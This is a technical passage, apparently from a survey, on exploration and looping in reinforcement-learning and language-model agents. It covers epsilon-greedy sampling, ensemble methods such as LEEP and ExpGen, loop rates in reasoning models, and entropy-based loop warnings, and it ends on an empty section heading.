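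Usually, fewer steps are dangerous. If a fatal action is available at only ten of the 100 steps, the agent survives 88% of the time with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Sampling from the learned policy can be safer still, because training lowers the probability of actions that ended badly. An agent that gives fatal actions a total probability of 0.01% at each step survives 100 steps 99% of the time. In an unfamiliar level, though, the agent may not recognize which actions are fatal.

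Acting at random only when the agent is stuck confines the risk to a few steps, but the risk at each of those steps is high. If one of four actions is fatal, a uniformly random move kills the agent 25% of the time, and the agent survives ten such moves only 6% of the time.

Independent random steps are also a slow way to explore because they keep canceling each other out. On an open grid, an agent that moves at random is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ squares from its starting point after $n$ steps, or 10 squares after 100 steps and 100 squares after 10,000. If the sides of Charniak's maze were ten times as long, a random agent would need more than 100 times as many moves to find the star.

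Exploration is slower still when the learned policy keeps returning the agent to earlier states, as it can in a loop. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the chance of making three particular random moves in a row is $0.0125^3$, or about one in 500,000. Unlike independent noise, an ensemble or a separate exploration policy can keep the agent moving in a useful direction.

### The stuck rule in Overcooked

A well-known stuck-triggered rule comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study how well people and trained agents cooperate. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points.

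The researchers trained networks to imitate recorded human play and used them as stand-ins for human partners. These imitators sometimes got stuck repeating an action, for instance by walking into each other. The researchers made an imitator act at random if it had been stuck in the same position for three or more steps. As far as they could tell, this had no significant side effects.

Later accounts of the rule differ. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) describes it as part of the game itself, which forces agents to act at random after more than three steps in one place. The paper notes that 58% of the actions in the human recordings were "do nothing", so the imitators learned to stand still most of the time. Some later projects, including that paper's, also stopped the imitators from choosing to stay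 put. Scores under different versions of these rules are not directly comparable.

The rule can make a tested agent look better than it is. If the agent blocks a narrow passage and never gives way, the imitator's random move may clear the passage, and the soup they then deliver counts towards the agent's score. With a partner that doesn't follow the rule, they might stay stuck until time runs out. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark that includes Overcooked kitchens, describes deadlocks that lasted until a random action or the end of the episode, but does not measure how common they were.

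A rule based on position also detects loops poorly. It can trigger when an agent waits beside a pot for 20 steps, and it never triggers when an agent paces between two squares.

The rule may also hide a problem that better training would fix. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) describes trained agents that stood still in corners or repeatedly put down and picked up the same onion. Starting training episodes from a wider range of states raised the average score with unfamiliar partners from 59 to 140 in one kitchen and from 138 to 193 in another. Random moves might have raised the original agents' scores too, but the agents would not have learned how to act in those states.

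### Choosing a setting without using the test levels

Every rule except plain sampling has at least one number to set, and choosing that number using scores on the test levels inflates the reported result. If eleven settings are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest average score will be about 1.6 standard errors too high, which is 8 points if the standard error is 5 points.

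The tester should therefore keep separate sets of levels for training, for choosing the setting, and for a single final test. The levels used to choose the setting should be unfamiliar in the same way as the test levels. If the test puts the star on new squares, these levels should put it on other new squares. New random seeds for familiar levels aren't enough, because the temperature that works best on those levels may work badly on unfamiliar ones.

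Testing a few settings is usually enough, such as temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and $\epsilon$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. For a rule that adds random moves when the agent is stuck, the tester can try two or three waiting times with either one or five random moves. If fatal errors are worse than timeouts, it makes sense to set a limit on fatal errors first, then choose the setting with the most successes within that limit. For claims about many games, Machado and colleagues recommend choosing settings on some games and testing them on others.

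### Comparing greedy and sampled play

A paired evaluation shows what the randomness changed:

1. Freeze one version of the network and fix the list of levels and random seeds. ProcGen picks a different subset of levels each time unless someone sets the seed. In one of Keshari's comparisons between two network designs, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27 across three such subsets.
2. Run the greedy and sampled agents on every level, along with a uniformly random player. In a deterministic game, one greedy run per level is enough, but the sampled agent needs several.
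3. Sort the episodes into the four outcomes described earlier, with the same definition of a loop for every agent.
4. Compare the outcomes level by level.

The following results are invented and show one sampled run on each of 200 levels.

| Greedy outcome | Sampled: success | Sampled: fatal error | Sampled: loop | Sampled: other timeout | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 94 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 110 |
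| Fatal error | 2 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Loop | 28 | 4 | 18 | 10 | 60 |
| Other timeout | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 124 | 38 | 18 | 20 | 200 |

Sampling raises the number of successes modestly, from 110 to 124, but it changes the failures more. Loops fall from 60 to 18, while fatal errors almost double, from 20 to 38. Whether sampling is worthwhile depends on how bad a fatal error is.

The tester can attribute a gain to escaped loops only if the number of loops falls. That fall isn't enough evidence by itself, because an agent can also avoid a loop by dying first or by wandering until time runs out. Here, the greedy agent looped on 28 of the 30 newly solved levels, so escaped loops plausibly explain most of the new successes.

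A more direct test is to run the greedy agent until it enters a loop, save the game, and continue from that point with each action rule. The runs are identical up to the save, so any later difference comes from the action rule. Continuing with uniformly random moves as well shows whether the learned probabilities helped. If random moves reach the goal just as often, the agent only needed to get out of the loop, and its learned probabilities didn't help after that.

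## Exploring only where the agent is unsure

Random noise disrupts moves the agent already knows, and a rule that triggers exploration when the agent gets stuck does nothing until the agent is already in trouble. Disagreement among several agents trained on the same game can give an earlier signal. The agents should all choose the same move in states where training taught them the right one, but they may have picked up different habits in other states. An agent can then take the move they agree on and explore where they disagree.

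### LEEP: four linked policies

Ghosh and colleagues designed LEEP as a practical approximation to the epistemic POMDP. Four policies stand in for the many environments that remain possible after training:

1. For each policy, draw levels at random from the 200 training levels, putting each one back after drawing it. With 200 draws, a policy gets about 127 different levels and shares about 80 of them with any other policy.
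2. Let each policy play only its own levels and learn from them with PPO.
3. Build a linked policy. For each action, take the largest probability that any member gives it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{link}}(a|s) = \frac{m(s,a)}{\sum_b m(s,b)}, \qquad m(s,a) = \max_i \pi_i(a|s)$$

4. Penalize each member by $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\text{link}})$ in the states it visits, with $\alpha = 1$, and continue training.
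5. Use the linked policy as the finished agent.

Suppose two members meet a new maze, and each is nearly certain of a different move.

| Move | Member A | Member B | Linked policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| Left | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.495 |
| Down | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Each member's KL from uniform is 1.22, but the linked policy's is only 0.64. The linked policy randomizes almost entirely between the two moves that some member recommends. If this state came up in training, each member would incur a penalty of 0.63. If both members had put 97% probability on up, the linked policy would do the same and the penalty would be zero.

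Taking the maximum gives a single member that disagrees with the rest more influence than averaging would. If three of four members assign 97% probability to up and the fourth assigns 97% to left, averaging gives left 25%, while LEEP gives it 49.5%.

The penalty discourages members from learning tricks that work only on their own levels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a penalty of this general kind leads to the best policy for the approximate problem if its weight is large enough. For a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.999 and four members, the proof requires a weight of about 3.5 million. LEEP uses a weight of 1, chosen through a search on Maze, so the evidence for the algorithm is its experimental results rather than the proof.

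### What LEEP gained

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four ProcGen games, with five runs of each. On new levels, LEEP beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched PPO in BigFish with less variation between runs. When trained on only 50 mazes, PPO did worse than random play on new ones, but LEEP did not.

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) presents curves of scores on new levels for agents trained for 25 million and 50 million steps.

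| Game | PPO, 25M steps | LEEP, 25M steps | PPO, 50M steps | LEEP, 50M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4.6 |

LEEP's advantage in Dodgeball appears only after the longer training. In Heist, it solved about 45% of new levels and PPO about 24%. The uniformly random player in Keshari's tests solved about 32%, so part of LEEP's gain comes just from avoiding PPO's harmful behavior.

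Ghosh and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method and tested the variants on Maze and Heist. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Averaging the members' probabilities instead of taking the maximum lowered the score on new levels. Distral, a similarly structured method designed for learning several tasks at once, sped up training but did not generalize as well as LEEP.

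LEEP did badly in some games outside the original four. In StarPilot it scored 3.2 on new levels against 24.9 for PPO, and in Miner 1.1 against 7.8. It also scored far below PPO on the training levels of both games, so it had failed to learn even those, possibly because its four members split the training steps that a single PPO agent would get, leaving each with a quarter.

### ExpGen: a separate policy for exploring

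When LEEP's members disagree, the agent chooses randomly among their favorites at every step, and such choices can cancel each other out. ExpGen, the method that Zisselman and colleagues propose, hands control to a policy that has learned how to explore:

1. Train one policy to visit as many different states as possible. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current picture and the second most similar picture from earlier in the episode. A familiar view therefore earns little. This policy has a memory and never receives the game's own reward.
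2. Train ten ordinary PPO policies, without memory, to earn the game's reward.
3. At each step of a test game, draw an action from each of the ten. If enough of them match, take that action.
4. Otherwise, follow the exploring policy for a random number of steps, two on average, and then consult the ensemble again.

The random number of steps helps prevent a new kind of loop. If the exploring policy always took one step, it could move the agent to a square where the ensemble agreed on going straight back.

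The exploring policy can't replace the ensemble, because it learns to stay away from the cheese. Reaching the cheese ends the episode, so the agent gets no more new views. The ensemble has to detect when the goal is within reach and take over.

ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for LEEP, the previous best method. It solved 74% of new levels in Heist. The Maze scores below, from a separate comparison in the same paper, show where the improvement came from.

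| Agent | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| PPO with memory | 9.5 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble, random action when members disagree | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| LEEP | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| ExpGen | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Switching to random actions when the ensemble disagrees raises PPO's score by 0.6 points. Replacing those random actions with the exploring policy adds another 2.0, so the choice of exploratory actions mattered much more here than the timing.

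A single policy trained on a mixture of both rewards did worse than ExpGen at every setting tested, although the best mixture beat PPO. The mixture has one fixed balance between exploring and seeking reward, whereas ExpGen can switch between the two within an episode.

The agreement threshold is six of ten members in Maze, eight in Heist, and one in CoinRun, StarPilot, FruitBot, BossFight and Leaper. With a threshold of one, any member's choice counts as agreement, so the exploring policy never acts. ExpGen scores higher than PPO in StarPilot (31.0 against 24.9), but this improvement therefore can't come from exploring at test time.

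Exploration also doesn't solve every problem with new levels. In BigFish, ExpGen scored 6.0, while IDAAC, a method that trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features of the picture, scored 18.5. An ExpGen ensemble built from IDAAC agents also scored 18.5 in BigFish, and it still scored 7.8 in Maze and 7.2 in Heist. Dodgeball remained hard for all these methods.

### Why exploring carries over to new mazes

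Zisselman and colleagues measure the *generalization gap* as the share of the training score that an agent loses on new levels. With 200 training mazes, they report a gap of 1.7% for the exploring policy and 38.8% for a reward-seeking one. The corresponding gaps were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner.

The 1.7% figure is uncertain. In a later table, the exploring policy scores 33.9 on training mazes and 31.3 on new ones at the setting the method adopts, a gap of 7.7%. That is still far below 38.8%.

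A small gap alone proves little, since a uniformly random player also has almost no gap. But the exploring policy was also good at its task. In Maze, it earned more than 90% of the exploration reward earned by a hand-written rule that follows the right-hand wall and avoids the goal.

The proposed explanation is that a reward-seeking policy can memorize which route leads to reward in each training maze. Exploring a maze well doesn't depend on which of many possible goals it contains, so an exploring policy has less to memorize about each maze.

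Another experiment shows that exploring during training isn't enough for an agent to generalize if it can still memorize the training mazes. An agent with memory couldn't see the walls or the goal, so it had to discover each maze by moving around. It solved 85% of its 128 training mazes but did no better than a random player on new ones. It had apparently learned to recognize which training maze it was in and recall the route to the goal.

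*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to learning from people. Volunteers played 200 levels of Maze or Heist 20 times each. Some saw the whole level, and others saw only the area around the player, so they had to search. Networks that imitated the players with the limited view did better on new levels, although both groups of networks received images of the whole level.

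The paper's theory includes an error term proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of level-specific information the demonstrator uses and $m$ is the number of levels. Halving that information reduces this term as much as doubling the number of levels. But the method needs human demonstrations, so its results don't directly replace ExpGen's.

### Exploring during training instead

LEEP and ExpGen change what the agent does in a test level, while EDE and Explore-Go broaden its experience during training so that fewer test states are unfamiliar.

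*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) illustrates the benefit with a five-by-five grid. During training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is at the other end of the same edge. At test time, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. Q-learning agents learned the training route quickly whether they explored epsilon-greedily or favored actions they had rarely tried. Only those that favored rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from the new corner.

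EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble) extends this to games with too many states to count visits. Several value estimators, called heads, share most of one network. For each action, every head predicts a range of possible returns instead of a single average. EDE measures how much the heads disagree about each part of that range, and adds a bonus for disagreement when it chooses an action:

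$$a = \arg\max_a \bigl[Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)\bigr]$$

Suppose two heads both predict that an action will return either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The outcome is uncertain, but the heads agree, so there is no bonus. If one head predicts a certain 10 and the other a certain 0, the average is still 5, but now $\sigma_{\text{epi}}$ is 5. More experience could show which head is right, so the action is worth trying.

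On new ProcGen levels, EDE achieved almost three times the median normalized score of QR-DQN, the value-learning method it builds on, though in some games it did not improve significantly. Exploration bonuses based on total uncertainty did worse than an ordinary DQN, which supports separating uncertainty caused by ignorance from uncertainty caused by randomness. On Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow and 4.6% for PPO.

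Keshari's audit found that EDE's released code makes the agent act at random 5% of the time during testing. The training method still accounts for what the agent learned, but the published scores include the effect of these random actions.

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) begins each training episode with a random number of pure exploration steps, up to 200 in ProcGen. The agent then trains with PPO from wherever it has ended up, learning only from the steps that follow. It therefore practices from many starting points, including places its usual route would never reach.

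A small demonstration of Explore-Go uses four training mazes, each with its own background color and starting position. On the shortest routes, the color alone predicts the right move, and ordinary PPO often failed when the color was new. Explore-Go made the agent practice different moves against each color, so color no longer predicted the right move, and the agent did significantly better on new colors. This shows how visiting more of the reachable states during training can help in states the agent can't reach during training.

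On ProcGen, Explore-Go made no clear difference in 11 of 16 games. It may have helped in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, and may have done slightly worse than PPO in Chaser and Ninja. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring policy was weak. In the three games where Explore-Go may have helped, other objects move on their own, so the situation changes even if the player hardly explores.

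### Setting the temperature by disagreement

As mentioned earlier, disagreement can also control how random a softmax policy is. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the action values from two training runs and set the temperature in each state to

$$\tau(s) = \max\left(\tau_{\min},\ \frac{\max_a |Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)|}{\kappa}\right)$$

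They prove that the KL divergence between the two resulting policies is then at most $2\kappa$. For example, suppose one run gives two actions values of 1.0 and 0 in an unfamiliar state, and the other gives them 0 and 1.0. At a fixed temperature of 0.1, each policy would choose a different action with 99.995% probability. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the temperature rises to 2, and each policy chooses its higher-valued action with 62% probability. Where the runs' values agree, the temperature stays at its minimum.

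The method is meant to make separately trained agents behave alike, so that a developer who changes the reward can tell whether a difference in behavior comes from that change or from chance. It is not meant for exploring new levels. The practical version, QED, needs only one run and sets the temperature during training based on how much two value networks in that run disagree.

Across 18 simulated control tasks, QED reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold with similar returns. At the strictest settings, returns fell by about 5% with one base algorithm and more than 10% with the other. Hussing and colleagues tested the agents on their training tasks, so the results don't show whether this temperature rule would help in unfamiliar environments.

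### What the extra agents cost

LEEP uses the same total number of game steps as one PPO agent, but it has four networks to update. Ghosh and colleagues ran each on its own graphics processor, and a run of 50 million steps took about five hours. They could not add more networks without a large slowdown because memory was limited.

ExpGen trains ten reward-seeking policies and one exploring policy for 25 million steps each, or 275 million steps in total. The extra training probably doesn't explain its success in Maze, because PPO scored only 5.8 there with twice the usual training, and the ensemble that chose random actions scored 6.2 with almost as much training as ExpGen.

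A smaller ensemble may be enough. In Maze, ExpGen scored 8.0 with four members and 8.2 with ten. Four members and an exploring policy would need 125 million steps, less than half as many as the full setup with ten members.

### Shared mistakes and false alarms

Agreement among ensemble members is good evidence that a move is right only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose each of ten members has a 30% chance of choosing a particular wrong move. At least six will choose it only 4.7% of the time if their errors are independent, but all ten will choose it 30% of the time if they learned the same shortcut. In that case, the agent confidently makes the wrong move.

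Resampling the training levels doesn't remove a shortcut that works in all of them. In the earlier maze example, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, so it is there in every sample too. All the members could learn to go to that corner, and they would still agree when the cheese was somewhere else.

Disagreement can also fail to reveal unfamiliar input, as it did for the DQN ensemble in Charpentier and colleagues' noise tests. An estimate of how far a state is from the training data could supplement disagreement, although it may miss subtle changes.

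The opposite error occurs when several moves are equally good. If each of ten members chooses up or left with equal probability, at least six agree 75% of the time, but at least eight agree only 11% of the time. With the threshold of eight used in Heist, the agent would use the exploring policy in 89% of such cases, even though either move would be fine.

Exploring may be unsafe. Training somewhat discourages ExpGen's exploring policy from dying, because death ends the episode and stops its reward. Training doesn't discourage damage that lets the episode continue, and might even encourage it if a broken object looks new. In an unfamiliar level, the policy may also fail to recognize a fatal move. Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding an ensemble that estimates how much worse each action is than the alternatives, so that the agent can reject actions the ensemble's members classify as dangerous.

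### Asking for help

The agent can ask a person instead of exploring when a wrong move could do serious harm. Suppose a random move has a 25% chance of being fatal and the penalty for dying is 10 points. Asking is better than a random move if the answer is reliable and the penalty for asking is less than 2.5 points. The agent must also ask while it can still act on the answer. In CoinRun, asking is useless once the agent has jumped towards the lava.

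Action entropy is a weak trigger for such requests because it is low when an agent is confident but wrong. The maze agent that gives moving left a 98% probability would not make a request. Disagreement among ensemble members could catch that error, but only if the other members had learned different habits. In the training experiment by Satici and Roberts described earlier, action entropy alone was also a poor guide to when to request a reward, but it worked much better when combined with the reward model's uncertainty.

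The agent can avoid asking about harmless ties by comparing the members' value estimates and asking only if some members expect one of the moves to be much worse.

A tester can evaluate a trigger by recording when it fires and what the agent would have done without help. Suppose the agent would choose wrongly in 100 of 1,000 states, and the trigger fires in 150 states, including 60 of those 100. Asking for help in 150 randomly chosen states would catch only 15 errors on average, so the trigger is useful. It still misses 40 errors, and the tester should check how many of those would be fatal.

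## Loops in language-model reasoning and agents

A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens and whose state is all the text so far. A language-model agent also calls tools, for example to run a command or search the web. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The model reasons, calls a tool and receives the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task or reaches a limit on turns, time or spending.

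A tool call is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Averaging entropy over those tokens can hide the model's uncertainty about a choice. Suppose a call has 20 tokens, the format dictates 19 of them, and the model is evenly split between two file names for the last. The choice of file has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the average per token is 0.03.

### Why a growing context doesn't prevent loops

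A greedy language model can repeat a sentence ten times and then move on, so repetition alone doesn't prove that it is stuck. In Charniak's maze, by contrast, a greedy agent without memory is stuck if it returns to an earlier square even once. The language model differs because every token and tool result makes its context longer, so the full state doesn't recur. The context also works as a memory. If a command has failed, for example, the model can use the error message when it chooses what to do next.

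Memory helps only if it changes what the model does next, and it can also make repetition more likely. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, plotted the probability of the most likely next token in two looping responses. In both, that probability rose towards 1 after the final loop began.

This matters for sampling. If an agent has the same chance of leaving a loop on every lap, it gets out eventually. Suppose instead that the chance is 50% on the first lap and halves on each later lap. The chance of never leaving is then

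$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{8}\right)\cdots \approx 0.29$$

even though the agent could leave on any lap.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Circular Reasoning* that loops can arise from how a model weights earlier text. When predicting a token, the models they studied give most weight to the very beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once repeated text fills the recent part, the models give that part even more weight, which makes another repetition more likely.

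A model can also repeat an idea without repeating the words. If each token of a 200-token paragraph has a 99% chance of matching the previous version, the whole paragraph matches only 13% of the time. Duan, Pang and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal representations and found that the ideas began to cycle before the text did.

### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. Each model wrote 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or word pieces) at least 20 times.

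| Model | Parameters | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

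These rates depend on a strict definition of looping. When ten appearances of a 10-gram were enough to count as a loop, QwQ's rate rose from 4% to 49%. Among the inspected responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all contained harmless repetition, such as repeated use of a long formula.

Within each family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 models were *distilled* from QwQ, meaning that they learned from text written by that larger model. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so the gap between 4% and 30% suggests that the student learned some of the teacher's probabilities wrongly.

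Loop rates also depended on problem difficulty. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems because they often found the answer and then got stuck generating statements about how they would present it. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had some extra reinforcement learning, which barely changed its loop rate.

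In all nine models, looping decreased as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at higher temperatures. But the OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

### A hard step next to an easy one

To isolate the causes, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial route-finding task. A start node leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Each example lists the connections, the start and the goal, followed by a walk for the network to imitate. At every node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The node labels change from one example to the next, so the network can't memorize a route.

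Jumping back is easier to learn than choosing the right branch, because the start is written in the example, while finding the right branch requires tracing each one to its end. A network that can't tell the five branches apart does best in training by giving each one an equal share of the 0.7 probability, or 0.14. Jumping back still has a probability of 0.3, so a greedy network returns to the start every time.

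More generally, suppose the easy action has probability $p$ in training and the network can't distinguish the correct action from $n-1$ others. Greedy choice then picks the easy action whenever

$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$, three branches are enough. Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*, although the network is only hedging its predictions.

A network with about 85 million parameters looped in this way. When it chose greedily, it reached the goal only 5.5% of the time, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, which made the right one easier to identify, the looping disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

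The table shows why a higher temperature is only a partial remedy. The table applies to a simplified network with no memory and exactly the probabilities above.

| Temperature | Chance of jumping back from the junction | Average jumps back before taking a branch | Chance that the branch is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | Never takes one | – |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9.0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 | 20% |
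| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 20% |

Raising the temperature gets the network past the junction sooner, but it doesn't help the network choose a branch. The trained network behaved similarly. At a temperature of 0.2, it jumped back 6.2 times on average and reached the goal 19.8% of the time.

In a second version, the training walks sometimes tried a wrong branch and came back, so the network learned to make several attempts. Its accuracy rose from almost zero with greedy choice to 72% at a temperature of 1. However, its walks averaged 67 steps, while a perfect learner would need 25 and almost always succeed. Sampling let the network keep guessing, which lengthened its walks.

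### The same error on every return

The second mechanism doesn't require a hard choice. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one followed a branch chosen uniformly at random to its end, then returned to the start if the branch was wrong. The correct probability for each branch at the junction is then 0.2, which is easy to learn. The trained network came close, but it slightly favored some branches and tended to favor the same ones each time it returned.

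Greedy choice turned this small preference into a loop. The network visited its most-used branch 11.8 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of cases. Its top choice stayed the same between consecutive returns to the junction 80% of the time. Its second choice stayed the same 60% of the time even though the network never took it, so the persistence can't come only from copying earlier moves.

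Accuracy was about 99% at every positive temperature tested, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Sampling can fix this behavior because the learned probabilities are nearly right.

The researchers also removed the loops without using randomness. In the training walks, they lowered the probability of each branch already tried by 0.1 and gave the difference to the untried branches. The greedy network then never revisited a branch and always reached the goal. This is the elimination strategy from the guessing game. The original training walks did not train the network to use its memory this way, because they were as likely to repeat a failed branch as to try a new one.

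In the route-finding task with the hard choice, loops became much harder to escape when one training walk in 1,000 did nothing but go back and forth. The network's probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of jumps back increased from 6.2 to 33.5.

All these figures for the artificial task come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained the networks after finding a data-padding error. Pipis and colleagues conclude that temperature is a stopgap when the learning errors are large. Real models may combine both mechanisms with others, and the study doesn't measure how much each contributes to loops in mathematical reasoning.

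### An early warning in terminal agents

In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal. They found that the entropy of an agent's actions starts to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent begins repeating itself. The note is an informal blog post, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

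The warning system compares the agent's most recent turns with turns from runs that didn't loop:

1. Calculate the entropy of each action from its token probabilities.
2. Keep the values from a sliding window of recent turns.
3. Compare them with the non-looping values using a Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one group tends to have higher values than the other.
4. Treat a large difference as a warning.

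For example, 20 recent turns and 200 baseline turns form 4,000 pairs. If the recent turn has the higher entropy in only 800 of them, the share is 0.20, where 0.50 would mean no difference. This share is the AUROC.

The test's p-value usually overstates the evidence, because neighboring turns tend to be alike and the system repeats the test as the run goes on. It is safer to choose the warning threshold by counting false alarms on separate runs.

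Duan, Shieh and colleagues then tried two remedies. *Adaptive temperature* makes the agent's token choices more random, and *summarization* replaces the agent's long history with a shorter account.

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature prevented more loops than summarization did, but most loops remained with either method. The researchers still favor summarization because they found it more stable and better at preserving task accuracy in strong models.

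Summarizing can hurt weaker models. *TIDE* reports a score that rewards solving more tasks and solving them sooner. Across four small models and five environments, asking the agent to summarize its history lowered this score in 19 of 20 comparisons. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model doing simulated household tasks, the score fell from 38.3 to 25.5. The agents apparently wrote these summaries routinely rather than in response to a warning, so the result doesn't directly contradict the research note. A poor summary may leave out which attempts have already failed.

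### Evidence for and against the entropy signal

Two other studies link low entropy with repetition. *TIDE* found that actions inside loops had much lower entropy than other actions. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, found that coding agents were more likely to repeat tool calls, explore excessively and issue faulty commands on low-entropy turns. During training, they penalized the lowest-entropy fifth of turns and unnecessarily long runs. The resulting agents solved more tasks and used 39.8% fewer tokens than agents trained with GRPO, although this doesn't show how much the entropy penalty contributed. Neither study tested whether entropy falls long before a loop.

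In reasoning models, by contrast, Duan, Pang and colleagues found that entropy dropped abruptly when the text began to repeat. The passage just before the repetition contained many high-entropy words such as "But" and "Wait". A slow fall in entropy may therefore be specific to agents, or to the way the research note measured it.

Their own warning system uses the model's internal activations instead of entropy. Across eight models, it predicted 64% to 76% of loops of repeated statements, typically about 40 sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal responses. The test sets contained roughly equal numbers of looping and normal responses. If only 10% of responses looped and the system caught 76% of loops with a 28% false-alarm rate, fewer than one in four of its warnings would be correct.

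**Falling entropy can also be a sign of progress.** *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) reports that entropy generally falls after a good tool call and tends to rise after a poor one. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), a Qwen model solving school mathematics problems was more often right when its entropy fell at every reasoning step. The size of the total fall didn't predict success.

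For failures in general, the direction of the signal varies:

- In *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which examined failed terminal tasks, 72% of the passages that caused the failure were in the top fifth of their run for entropy.
- *AlphaDiana* (2026) tested one model with several *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Failed runs were long and had low entropy under one harness, but had higher entropy than successful runs under another.
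- *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) found that entropy is high while a coding agent reasons and drops sharply when it writes the action. The sign of failure points one way in the reasoning and the opposite way in the action, so averaging the two can cancel it out.

Some of these differences may arise because an agent is uncertain when it first makes a mistake, then grows more confident as it repeats it. A monitor that checks only for high uncertainty would miss the later repetitions. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token-level confidence can stay high as an agent enters a loop, so it measures repetition separately.

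*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty could predict failure in long web-research and expert-question tasks. Halfway through a run, no uncertainty measure had an average AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the agent's stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so early confidence was a poor predictor of whether the final answer would be correct. The study covers all failures, not just loops, but its results are a reason not to stop a run on an entropy warning alone.

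The baseline also needs to come from the same model and harness. Zhang and Zhang, for example, found that making agents reason before they act lowers the entropy of their actions. Even stable entropy doesn't prove that an agent is reasoning well. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues describe trained agents whose reasoning looks varied but follows fixed templates regardless of the input.

### Loop rates in larger and newer models

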